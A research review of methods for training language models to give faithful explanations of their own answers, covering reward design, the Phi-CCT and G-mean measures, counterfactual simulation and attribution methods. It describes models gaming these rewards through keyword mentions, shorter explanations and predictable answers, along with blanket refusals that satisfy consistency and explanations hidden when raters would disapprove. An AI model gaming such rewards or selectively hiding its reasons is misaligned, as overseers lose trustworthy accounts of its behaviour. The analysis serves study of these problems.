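An explanation given after the answer can still disclose what influenced the model, although a dependence reward is no use in that case. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) reward this disclosure. They insert a word or a user's opinion into a prompt and check whether the model's answer changes. The explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

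In one example, the model is asked why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. It answers "to be helpful". When the prompt says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the answer changes to "to take credit". A faithful explanation would mention that "secretly" suggests Jordan was hiding something.

### How the reward works

The training questions come from e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and Social-IQA, which asks about everyday social situations. For random-word insertions, a program finds a place where the grammar allows an extra adjective or adverb and tries several words. A language model then picks the most natural result. For user opinions, the program adds a sentence that always supports a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

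Before training, the model answers each question with and without the insertion, with random sampling turned off. If the two answers differ, the insertion counts as influential. Training with GRPO then repeats these steps:

1. Put the altered question and the model's answer to it in a fresh context.
2. Sample 16 explanations of that answer.
3. Search each explanation for the inserted word or, for an opinion, the person who holds it, such as "colleague".
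4. Give each explanation its reward of 1 or 0.
5. Compare each reward with the average of the 16 and update the model.

All 16 explanations concern the same insertion, so their rewards differ only if some mention it and others do not. If the insertion was influential and four explanations mention it, those four get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other twelve about −0.58. If none of the 16 mentions it, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The loss covers only the explanation, so training does not directly reward the model for changing its answer.

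Most insertions don't change the answer. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) inserted random words into questions from ComVE, a commonsense benchmark. Only 1.4% of the insertions changed the answer of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. On data like that, a model could earn the reward 98.6% of the time by never mentioning an insertion. Cheah and colleagues therefore keep generating insertions until they have enough that change the answer, then randomly discard examples from the larger group until they have equal numbers that do and don't change it. A model that always or never mentions the insertion is then right on half the examples and earns an average reward of 0.5.

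### The Phi-CCT score

To evaluate the trained models, Cheah and colleagues use the phi-Correlational Counterfactual Test (Phi-CCT), which Siegel and colleagues introduced. It is the correlation, over a whole dataset, between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Each example falls into one of four groups:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
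| Did not change it | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The score is

Phi-CCT = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A balanced set of 2,000 examples might yield 800 true positives, 200 false negatives, 130 false positives and 870 true negatives. The score's numerator is then 696,000 − 26,000 = 670,000 and its denominator is about 997,500, so the score is about 0.67. The average reward is (800 + 870) / 2,000 = 0.835.

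If the model mentions every insertion, FN and TN are both zero, so the correlation's numerator and denominator are zero too. The correlation is then strictly undefined, but Cheah and colleagues treat it as zero. The same happens if the model never mentions an insertion. If it decides by tossing a coin, each group has about 500 examples and the correlation is close to zero. Siegel and colleagues proved that, in general, mentions unrelated to influence have an expected score of zero.

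An older test covered only insertions that changed the model's answer, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in its explanation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, argued that a useful explanation must also leave out what made no difference.

Phi-CCT depends heavily on the share of insertions that are influential. If the model in the example above still mentioned 80% of influential insertions and 13% of the others, but only 1.4% of insertions were influential, its score would fall from 0.67 to about 0.23. Scores on balanced data therefore cannot be compared directly with scores on ordinary questions, where false alarms would far outnumber correct disclosures.

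### Results for Llama and Qwen

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B separately on each type of insertion. They tested every version on both types, using new questions from the training datasets and questions from two datasets not used in training, ComVE and StrategyQA. Each cell in the table gives the Phi-CCT score on the first group of questions, then on the second. The 95% confidence intervals range from about ±0.03 to ±0.07.

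| Model | Training | Random words | User opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | none | 0.048 / −0.073 | 0.038 / 0.012 |
| Llama3.1-8B | random words | 0.536 / 0.070 | 0.057 / 0.036 |
| Llama3.1-8B | user opinions | 0.178 / 0.108 | 0.664 / 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 0.210 / 0.069 | 0.058 / 0.048 |
| Qwen3-8B | random words | 0.404 / 0.093 | 0.069 / 0.138 |
| Qwen3-8B | user opinions | 0.208 / 0.115 | 0.607 / 0.691 |

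Both models improved substantially on the type of insertion they had trained on, as long as the questions came from familiar datasets. If about half of the explanations mentioned the insertion, a score of 0.664 would mean that roughly 83% of all explanations earned the reward.

On unfamiliar datasets, the improvement was large only for Qwen on user opinions, though Cheah and colleagues describe it as consistent. Llama's gain on user opinions was smaller. Even after training on random words, both models scored below 0.1 on them in unfamiliar datasets.

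Training on one type of insertion transferred little to the other. Cheah and colleagues write that Llama scored 0.178 on user opinions after training on random words, and they take this as a sign that it had learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure. In their results table, however, the 0.178 comes from training on opinions and testing on random words. The table is probably right, because its highest score for each type on familiar datasets comes from training on that type. By its figures, training on random words raised Llama's score on opinions only from 0.038 to 0.057, well within the margin of error. This removes the support for their argument that random words are too varied for a model to learn a fixed phrase.

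### Detecting influence and disclosing it

In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues used SFT to teach each model to detect whether an insertion had changed its answer. The model sees the question and the insertion and responds yes or no.

The paper's text reports correlations on user opinions after SFT of 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen, and up to 0.691 on unfamiliar datasets, but these are the disclosure results from the table above. In the separate SFT table, Qwen's correlation on opinions is 0.592 in familiar datasets and only 0.132 in unfamiliar ones. On random words, its correlation rose from 0.239 to 0.552 in familiar datasets.

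Llama's SFT results are hard to use. In the table, training on random words gave 0.114 on random words and 0.623 on opinions, while training on opinions gave 0.667 on random words and 0.271 on opinions. These rows look swapped. The training and test columns are also identical, so at least one column is probably a copying error.

When asked to explain their answers, the SFT models often gave generic replies, for example that the word did not affect the decision. Cheah and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model to detect influence but not to disclose it, whereas reinforcement learning teaches both. However, the two groups also practised different tasks, since the SFT models learned to give one-word answers and the reinforcement learning models learned to write explanations. A fairer comparison would use SFT on explanations that had earned the disclosure reward.

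In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap without changing the training method. They used an AI agent to find odd behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. Models trained to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour also became better at predicting whether a planted cue had changed their answer, although the training did not target cues of that kind. Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy at attributing its answer to the cue rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but Qwen3-8B did not improve.

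A model could learn to detect influence without observing its own workings, by learning from the labels which sorts of insertion usually matter. One test is to train a second model on the same labels. If the second model predicts the first one's behaviour equally well, there is no evidence that the first has special access to itself. Cheah and colleagues did not run this test, but Karvonen and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own.

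In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict, among other things, how removing a hint would change an answer. A model generally explained itself better than another model could explain it, even when the other model was more capable.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained a separate role within Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about the model's behaviour. The role averaged 0.907 at telling cases of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy, from other cases, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Two larger models trained on the same data averaged 0.684 and 0.647. It therefore remains open whether the models in Cheah and colleagues' experiment drew on information about themselves.

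### Ways to earn the reward without a better explanation

Cheah and colleagues looked for two kinds of gaming. One was copying large parts of the prompt into the explanation so that the inserted word was bound to appear. They measured the share of an explanation's words that also occur in the prompt and found no significant rise in explanations that correctly mentioned an influential insertion.

The other shortcut was to write shorter explanations, which are less likely to mention an insertion that didn't affect the answer. They had planned to treat a consistent difference in length between explanations that mentioned the insertion and those that didn't as a sign of a shortcut, and they found one. Explanations became shorter after training, especially those that did not mention the insertion. In one case, Qwen had to explain why it thought the poet Rumi had spent time in a state of euphoria.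 It wrote four sentences before training and one after training on user opinions. Neither explanation mentioned the inserted word, which had changed the answer.

Cheah and colleagues call this a risk-averse strategy but still conclude that the improvement is real. Some difference in length is natural, since mentioning an insertion takes extra words. Shorter explanations cannot account for the whole gain, because never mentioning the insertion scores only 0.5 on balanced data. But Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that shorter explanations give the reader less context.

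A more basic problem is that the program that looks for mentions matches words without checking how the explanation uses them. In an example from the paper, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the program inserts "tutorially" into option B. Llama chooses option A, that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. Its explanation after training on random words is that Remy would continue "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation gets the full reward because it contains the inserted word, even though it contradicts Llama's answer.

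The program also misses real disclosures. In another example, inserting "smilingly" changed Qwen's answer about a model doing a photo shoot from "yes" to "maybe". Qwen explained that the second sentence introduced the idea of smiling, which the first did not mention. This explanation identified the change but earned no credit. Cheah and colleagues write that the program accepts different forms of the inserted word, but it did not accept "smiling" here.

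Mentions of opinions can be equally uninformative. Qwen switched its answer from B to C because of a colleague's opinion when asked whether a cyclist riding down the road is fixing his bike. After training on opinions, it argued for C from the wording of the question and then added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This tells a reader that Qwen agrees with the colleague, but not that the colleague's opinion changed its answer. The statement is also false, since the inserted opinions always support wrong answers. Repeating the cue would not count as disclosure under Chua and Evans's stricter cue test. Counterfactual simulation training tests whether an explanation helps another model predict the answers.

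A model could also learn to mention an opinion whenever it matches the model's answer. Because the opinion is always wrong, it has probably changed the answer if the model agrees with it, and probably had no effect if the model disagrees. The model sees both the opinion and its own answer when it writes the explanation, so it could follow this rule without knowing how it would have answered if the opinion had been absent.

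Cheah and colleagues do not give a score for this rule, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement on opinions goes beyond it. The rule fails when the model would have chosen the same wrong answer without the opinion. In the one example of this that they print, both models trained on opinions correctly left the opinion out, so these models may have learned more than the rule. Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem in their cue test. In their uninfluenced cases, the cue agrees with the answer the model gives without it, so you can't tell from agreement alone whether the cue mattered.

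### Influence labels that go out of date

Cheah and colleagues used the untrained model to determine which insertions were influential, and did not update these labels during training. Training changes the model, so some of the labels may become wrong. Suppose a friend's opinion changed the untrained model's answer from B to C. If the partly trained model would answer B with or without the opinion, the opinion no longer influences it, but explanations that mention the friend still receive a higher reward.

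The paper is unclear about which model's answers the final evaluation used. Its description of the method says the evaluation uses the trained model's current answers, in which case some of the improvement could come from those answers shifting to fit the old labels. But its discussion of limitations says both training and evaluation use the original model's answers. In that case, a high score shows that the trained model can explain the original model's choices, which may differ from its own.

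The printed examples fit the second account. They cover 11 questions for each model, and the trained versions always have the same answer as the untrained version. On one question, the Llama version trained on random words has to explain answer B but writes that "the most logical answer is actually A". It still earns the reward because it does not mention the family's opinion, which had not changed the original answer.

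Old labels do not always cause a model to describe its former self. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used SFT to train Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if a cue were removed. The labels came from the original model throughout. They added a second term to the loss to keep the model's behaviour close to the original:

loss = −log p(correct explanation) + λ · KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

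With λ = 1, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. In a test with hints, when the two behaviours called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its current behaviour 79% of the time. Without the second term, its behaviour drifted further and its explanations fitted the original model better.

Guo and colleagues then generated new labels at every training step and controlled what share were true of the current model. Explanations tracked the model's current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels were correct, but became much less accurate at 60% or below. This threshold isn't firm, because in another experiment they used Llama's labels, which matched the original Qwen model's on only 53% of examples, and Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best. Their accuracy did fall, from 88% to 69%.

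These results suggest that fixed labels can work if the model's answers do not change much. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* describes the same risk and reduces it by alternating the main training with steps that pull the model's ordinary responses back towards the original ones. Cheah and colleagues describe no such safeguard and did not measure how far their models' answers drifted. They suggest rechecking influence at each training step so that the labels change with the model.

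They also gave no reward for correct answers and did not measure how training affected task performance. A model that follows a wrong opinion can still earn the full reward by mentioning it. The loss covers only the explanation, but the same weights produce the answer, so accuracy could have risen or fallen. Cheah and colleagues propose adding a task reward in future work, but warn that this could make training less stable or encourage gaming. Siegel and colleagues had already described one possible form of gaming, in which a model learns to explain itself faithfully except when human raters would disapprove of its real reasons.

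## Rewarding explanations that predict the model's answers to other inputs

Cheah and colleagues searched explanations for an inserted word, but this cannot show whether an explanation makes sense. Another approach is to give the explanation to a reader, who can be a person or another model, and check whether it helps them predict the original model's answer to a different prompt. Researchers call an explanation's ability to help with this prediction simulatability, and they call the reader the simulator.

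Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give an example of an explanation that fails this test in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. GPT-4 says it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it says the opposite. Across their tests, how convincing people found an explanation had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well it predicted other answers. Training on human approval is therefore unlikely to fix the problem, and they suggested training on a simulator's score instead.

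### Fine-tuning on consistent explanations

An early method with this aim used SFT rather than a reward. In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a question with an explanation, such as "Can sparrows fly?" and "all birds can fly", and had it write related questions that the explanation would settle, such as "Can penguins fly?". They then instructed Claude 2 to answer the related questions consistently with the first explanation, which here meant answering that penguins can fly. Finally, they finetuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on the resulting data.

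Consistency is the share of related questions on which a simulator correctly predicts the model's answer from the model's explanation. On the four datasets used in training, average consistency rose from 66.7% to 73.3% and accuracy from 56.1% to 58.8%. On seven other datasets, consistency rose from 76.1% to 79.4% and average accuracy from 66.5% to 68.8%, though accuracy fell on three of them.

Some of the extra accuracy may have come from imitating two stronger models. When Llama 2 generated its own training data for StrategyQA, consistency rose by 4.4% in relative terms but accuracy fell by 5.4%.

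Consistency can improve because the explanation changes or because the model's answers to other inputs change. When asked whether the film *Age of Ultron* came out after *Winter Soldier*, the model gave the two release years as its explanation both before and after fine-tuning. The explanation hardly changed, but the model's answers to related questions did, so they became easier to predict from the explanation and consistency rose from 0.06 to 0.95.

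### The five steps of Counterfactual Simulation Training

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) compare the simulator's prediction with what the model being trained actually answers. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST), works as follows:

1. Create pairs of prompts. In the cue setting, a program adds a cue to a question, and the question without the cue is the counterfactual input. In the general setting, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least". Every question has two answer options.
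2. Run the model on both prompts. For the original prompt it writes one chain of thought in the cue setting and 16 in the general setting.
3. Show a simulator the original question, the chain of thought and the answer, and have it predict the model's answer to the counterfactual input. If the prediction is right, the chain of thought counts as faithful.
4. If no chain of thought passes, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite it until the simulator predicts correctly, for up to ten attempts.
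5. Train the model towards the faithful responses and away from the unfaithful ones, then return to step 2, for up to six rounds.

The simulator also makes a prediction without seeing the chain of thought. Each prediction scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the score with the chain of thought minus the score without it measures what the chain of thought contributed. Suppose a model answers B when a professor favours B, and A when the prompt doesn't mention the professor. Given only the first answer, the simulator would probably predict B for the second prompt and score 0. If the model admits in its chain of thought that it deferred to the professor, the simulator can predict A and score 1. The difference of 1 means that the chain of thought helped, while a difference of −1 would mean that it misled the simulator.

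The rewriting model sees the reasoning and answers for both prompts. If the cue changed the answer, it is instructed to begin with the reasoning the model gave without the cue, state that it is changing its answer because of the cue, and finish with the cued answer. If the cue made no difference, it is instructed to state that in the new text.

In one physics question, the model must say how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A comment in the prompt marks a wrong option, "four times as much", as correct. Before training, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b simply stated that this option was correct. After training, it worked out that the pull would double, wrote that the marked answer "seems wrong physically" and chose it anyway. CST rewards this admission regardless of whether following the cue was sensible.

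The training loss has a positive and a negative term:

loss = −R · log p(faithful response) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(unfaithful response) + ε)

A response includes the reasoning and the answer, R is a weight, and ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. The first term falls as the faithful response becomes more likely, and the second falls as the unfaithful one becomes less likely. With R = 1 and ε ignored, an unfaithful response adds 0.92 to the loss if its probability is 0.9 and 0.04 if its probability is 0.1.

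The weight R is 5 for chains of thought that helped or misled the simulator. Setting R too high teaches the model to follow cues more often, because a chain of thought can usually help only when the cue changed the answer, and the loss covers the answer too. Hase and Potts chose 5 because it kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in large models. They also trained the model on some of its own responses to the counterfactual inputs to keep its other answers stable.

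### Results with cues

For cues, the main measure is the G-mean, the geometric mean of recall and one minus the false-alarm rate. Recall is the share of changed answers for which the simulator correctly predicts a change, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged answers for which it wrongly predicts one.

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

On SNLI's sentence-pair questions, CST raised gpt-oss-120b's recall from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the G-mean rises from √(0.12 × 0.97) = 0.34 to √(0.87 × 0.97) = 0.92. A simulator that never predicts a change would have a G-mean of 0, however rare changes are.

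Unlike Phi-CCT, the G-mean doesn't depend on how often cues change the answer. This makes it easier to compare settings, but a high score can hide many false alarms. If only 1% of answers changed, a recall of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 3% would produce more than three false alarms for every correct detection.

The G-mean rose by 0.31 to 0.48 on four datasets covering sentence pairs, law and two kinds of ethical questions. The simulator's score without the chain of thought stayed about the same, so the gain came from the reasoning.

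Cheah and colleagues' reward left open the shortcut of admitting to a cue whenever the answer agrees with it, but this shortcut would not explain the result on SNLI. One in five cues there pointed to the correct answer, which an accurate model would usually have given anyway. The shortcut would therefore cause false alarms in roughly a fifth or more of the cases where the cue didn't change the answer, far above the observed 3% or less.

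The table shows more G-means before and after CST. MMLU is a general-knowledge benchmark, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. The gpt-oss-20b model was trained only on MMLU.

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, cues favouring an answer | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, cues against an answer | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU, cues not used in training | 0.35 | 0.61 |
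| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, cues not used in training | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-20b | ARC science questions | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Everyday ethical questions | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MedQA | 0.25 | 0.72 |

The gains carried over to new datasets and to new cues, such as a user saying a ouija board gave them the answer. Before training, larger models' explanations revealed no more about cues than smaller models' did. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen model improved more than the 4-billion-parameter one but did not clearly beat a 30-billion-parameter version.

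CST barely helped with cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment that marks an option as incorrect. These cues changed Qwen3-235B's answer 18% of the time, almost as often as cues in favour of an answer (22%). The model learned its training examples perfectly but improved little on new questions that used the same cues. Hase and Potts suspect that the model has trouble with negation.

Prompting for faithful reasoning was much less effective than CST. The best prompt told Qwen3-235B that a simulator would use the model's reasoning to predict the model's answer to a related question. This raised the G-mean by 0.11, compared with 0.36 for CST.

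CST had no reward for correct answers, and accuracy usually fell by one or two points. In one exception, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on harder science questions from another benchmark barely changed after training on ARC, going from 90.2% to 90.1%. Hase and Potts expect that a reward for correctness would easily prevent the loss, but they did not test this.

### Predictable answers with uninformative reasoning

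CST produced much smaller gains in the general setting, where the counterfactual input is a related question. The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points, and some of that increase was unrelated to the chain of thought.

A model can game the simulator's score by making its answers more predictable without making its reasoning more informative. Suppose training raises the simulator's accuracy with the chain of thought from 72% to 76%. If its accuracy without the chain of thought stays at 70%, the reasoning has become more useful. If its accuracy without the chain of thought rises from 70% to 74%, the reasoning adds two points before and after training, and the whole gain comes from more predictable answers.

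Hase and Potts found the second pattern on two of their datasets, the everyday ethical questions and the law questions. But the advantage from seeing the chain of thought grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI, and from 1.5 to 3 points on questions about whether a claim of fairness is justified. On MMLU, the simulator's accuracy fell slightly both with and without the chain of thought.

Users may want a model that treats similar questions alike, so more predictable answers are not necessarily a flaw, but they aren't evidence of more faithful reasoning. CST's weighting favours chains of thought that help the simulator, but other successful responses still count as positive examples, so the loss allows answers to become more predictable without the reasoning becoming more faithful.

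The results may be weak partly because the original input doesn't show what the model needs to explain. In another experiment, Hase and Potts put the cue only in the counterfactual input, so the model had to guess which cue to discuss when describing in advance how it would react. Explaining how it would treat a marked answer didn't help predict its response to a prompt that instead quoted a professor. A related question can differ from the original in many more ways than the cue it contains.

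### Rewriting, reinforcement learning and verbalization fine-tuning

Rewriting gave better results than reinforcement learning alone in the cue setting. In the run without rewriting, gpt-oss-120b sampled eight chains of thought per question and was trained on the simulator's score. Reinforcement learning alone took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean of 0.78, compared with two hours with rewriting. On cues not used in training, it levelled off at about 0.67, compared with 0.81 for rewriting. It also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, whereas rewriting left the length almost unchanged.

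This advantage depends on how often rewriting succeeds. The rewriting model nearly always succeeded for cues, where the instructions supply the structure of an admission. It succeeded at most 70% to 80% of the time for related questions, so CST samples 16 chains of thought for them.

The closest alternative is verbalization fine-tuning (VFT), which Turpin and colleagues introduced in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). In VFT, a judge model looks for chains of thought that don't mention a cue's influence. Another model edits them to mention it, and the original model trains on the edited text with SFT. In Hase and Potts's comparison on MMLU, CST raised the G-mean by 0.27 and VFT by 0.05. CST had higher recall and fewer false alarms.

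The comparison somewhat favours CST because the G-mean is computed from the kind of simulator predictions that CST trains for, while VFT trains for a judge's verdict. Still, training only on added admissions does less to teach a model not to report influence when a cue made no difference, whereas CST also includes examples in which the model reports that it was not influenced.

### Changing the explanation or changing the behaviour

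In *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), a model states a general rule for how it handles a type of request, such as requests for hate speech. Separately, it responds to a request of that type. A panel of judge models scores whether the response fits the rule, and this score becomes the reward in a version of GRPO. Researchers can choose whether training improves the rules, changes the responses or does both.

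Updating the rules made Llama-3.1-8B much easier to predict. Google's Gemini used the rules to write requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36% of these before training and 92% afterwards, and still complied with nearly all the requests its rules allowed.

When training updated the responses instead, the success rate of attacks on Llama from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 15% to 0.5%. But the rules were still vague, and Gemini predicted Llama's responses to borderline requests less accurately with them than without them. Pres and colleagues also updated the rules and responses together, which gave intermediate results for both safety and prediction accuracy.

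Early versions of this training often collapsed into rules such as "be safe", which fit almost any response. Blanket refusal was another shortcut, because a model that says it refuses everything and then does so is perfectly consistent. To prevent these outcomes, Pres and colleagues had the model specify what it would and would not write and under what conditions, and they gave the judges conflicting ethical outlooks. They also added a second reward when updating the responses:

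reward = consistency score + α × engagement score

The engagement score penalises refusals that the rule doesn't call for, so it acts as a simple helpfulness reward weighted by α. It did not fully prevent such refusals. Training only the responses raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 10%, while training only the rules left the rate unchanged. General-knowledge accuracy stayed within about two points of the original in every version.

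### Is prediction enough?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) holds that an explanation is faithful if it helps a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. This standard applies whether or not the model's answer depends on the text of the explanation.

In a summary of the paper, Mayne and colleagues say they set causal dependence aside because improved models will be able to do more reasoning internally before they write anything, so their answers will depend less on what they write. A standard that required causal dependence would then reject more explanations, including accurate ones. They also argue that cue tests are losing their value because the most capable models now tend to ignore cues. Anthropic stopped using its cue test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Mayne and colleagues are right, CST has its largest gains in a setting that matters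 less for newer models.

Their measure is the normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations from 18 models helped simulators predict the models' answers to questions about health, business and ethics, using pairs of cases that mostly differed in one or two details. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the simulators' errors. For comparison, a simulator whose accuracy rises from 80% to 86% with the explanation makes 30% fewer errors. However, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, on the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve into the men when the two groups changed places.

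The main objection is that an explanation can predict behaviour without describing the process behind it. Suppose a model rejects loan applications because of the applicant's postcode but gives low income as the reason. If poorer applicants mostly live in the postcodes it rejects, the explanation will usually give the right prediction. Only a case where income and postcode point to different decisions, such as a wealthy applicant from one of those postcodes, would show that the explanation is wrong. A simulatability score therefore depends heavily on which counterfactual inputs the researchers choose.

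To test whether the benefit came from a model's knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced its explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer. The replacements removed 28% to 33% of the simulators' errors, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. They take this small but consistent advantage as evidence that models know something about themselves. But explanations from models with no access to the process that produced the answer gave about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it can't be evidence that the explanations are faithful to that process.

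An example from Hase and Potts raises the same difficulty. The model has to decide whether a man with a backpack who is looking at white objects on the ground must be hiking. It answers no, explaining that he might be on a street. The simulator predicts that the model would answer yes if he were on a mountain trail, but the model still answers no. After CST, the model explains that he could just be standing, and the simulator predicts correctly. Hase and Potts conclude that the old explanation was unfaithful because the location was not decisive. But the model could have used both reasons for its original answer, either of which was enough. The new explanation gives the reason that covers more cases, which is useful, but it does not show that the location played no part.

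Supporters of the predictive standard can reply that predictions are at least testable. Karvonen and colleagues treat explanations as claims about behaviour rather than accounts of internal computation, because the true causes are usually unknown. In one case, they propose that Gemma-3-27B misreads a short function that generates random numbers because the parameter names "max" and "min" mislead it. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", errors fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. This is good evidence that the names matter, though it doesn't show how the model processes them.

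### Simulators that are models

The simulators in CST are language models, so its results don't show directly that people would understand the new reasoning better. There is some evidence that models can stand in for people. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human simulators on StrategyQA about as well as they agreed with each other, though agreement was only moderate in both cases. Hong and Roth report in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) that explanations helped both people and models predict a model's behavior, but the size of the effect varied with the evaluator and the type of counterfactual input.

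A simulator may also predict correctly without using the explanation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises this concern about people, who may rely on their knowledge of the world. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a similar problem with models. Their simulators had to predict the outputs of text classifiers that had been wrong on half of the test items, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. With only a description of the task and the names of the categories, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they shared many of the classifiers' mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

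Hiding the category names created another shortcut. The best-scoring "explanations" only revealed which name belonged to which anonymous label and did not explain how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend testing this kind of leak as a baseline, using several simulators and including more of the cases that the original model gets wrong.

CST has some protection against these problems. In the general setting, Hase and Potts looked for questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator could not succeed by solving the question itself. Comparing the simulator's predictions with and without the chain of thought also removes what it could work out from the question and answer alone. Neither safeguard ensures that the simulator follows the reasoning. For example, when a chain of thought includes "I would answer (A)" before deferring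 to a professor who favours B, the simulator can copy the A.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour. These explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A reward based on a weak simulator could therefore favour explanations that mislead a more capable reader.

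## Rewarding agreement between explanations and attribution methods

A simulator tests an explanation on new prompts, so the result depends on which prompts researchers choose. An attribution method needs only the original prompt, because it estimates how much each word of that prompt contributed to an output. Researchers can apply the method to the model's answer and to its explanation, then reward explanations for which the two results agree.

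### What drove the answer and what drove the explanation

Suppose a model classifies the sentiment of "I hate mornings" as negative and then explains why. An attribution method gives each word one score for its effect on the answer and another for its effect on the explanation.

One such score is the Shapley value. A program hides all the words, reveals them one at a time and records how much each one changes the probability of the output. A word's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order. The number of combinations of visible words doubles with each extra word, so programs usually test only a sample. LIME, a method that takes less computation, hides random sets of words and fits a weighted sum that predicts the output's probability from the words still visible. Each word's weight is its score.

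Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, turned this comparison into a measure called CC-SHAP. They compute Shapley values for each token of the output, divide them by the sum of their absolute sizes and average them over the tokens. This gives one list of scores for the answer, a, and one for the explanation, e. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

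CC-SHAP = (a · e) / (‖a‖ ‖e‖)

It runs from −1 to 1. The table uses made-up scores for two explanations of the same answer.

| Output | I | hate | mornings | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: "negative" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | |
| "The word 'hate' expresses dislike." | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| "Mornings are tiring for most people." | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

For the first explanation, the products of the paired scores add up to 0.595, and the lengths of the two lists multiply to 0.599, so the similarity is 0.99. The other explanation sounds reasonable, but it depends mainly on "mornings", which had little effect on the answer.

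### The Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank

CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, and Parcalabescu and Frank tested only 100 examples per task. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used attributions that take less compute to build a much larger collection, the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, which contains over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models with 8 and 3 billion parameters. Its multiple-choice questions come from ECQA and CODAH, which test common sense, and from the easy and challenging parts of the ARC science benchmark.

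The model answers each question and then writes five explanations of its answer. LIME computes one list of scores for the answer and one for each explanation, using 500 versions of the prompt with different words hidden. Admoni and colleagues also compute attributions with layer integrated gradients (LIG), which adds up the model's sensitivity to each word as the input gradually changes from a blank baseline to the real prompt.

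They ranked the explanations by Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the scores and ignores their size:

Spearman = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of words, and d is the difference between a word's ranks in the two lists. The first explanation of "I hate mornings" puts the words in the same order as the answer and scores 1. The second swaps "hate" and "mornings", so Σd² is 2 and the score is 0.5.

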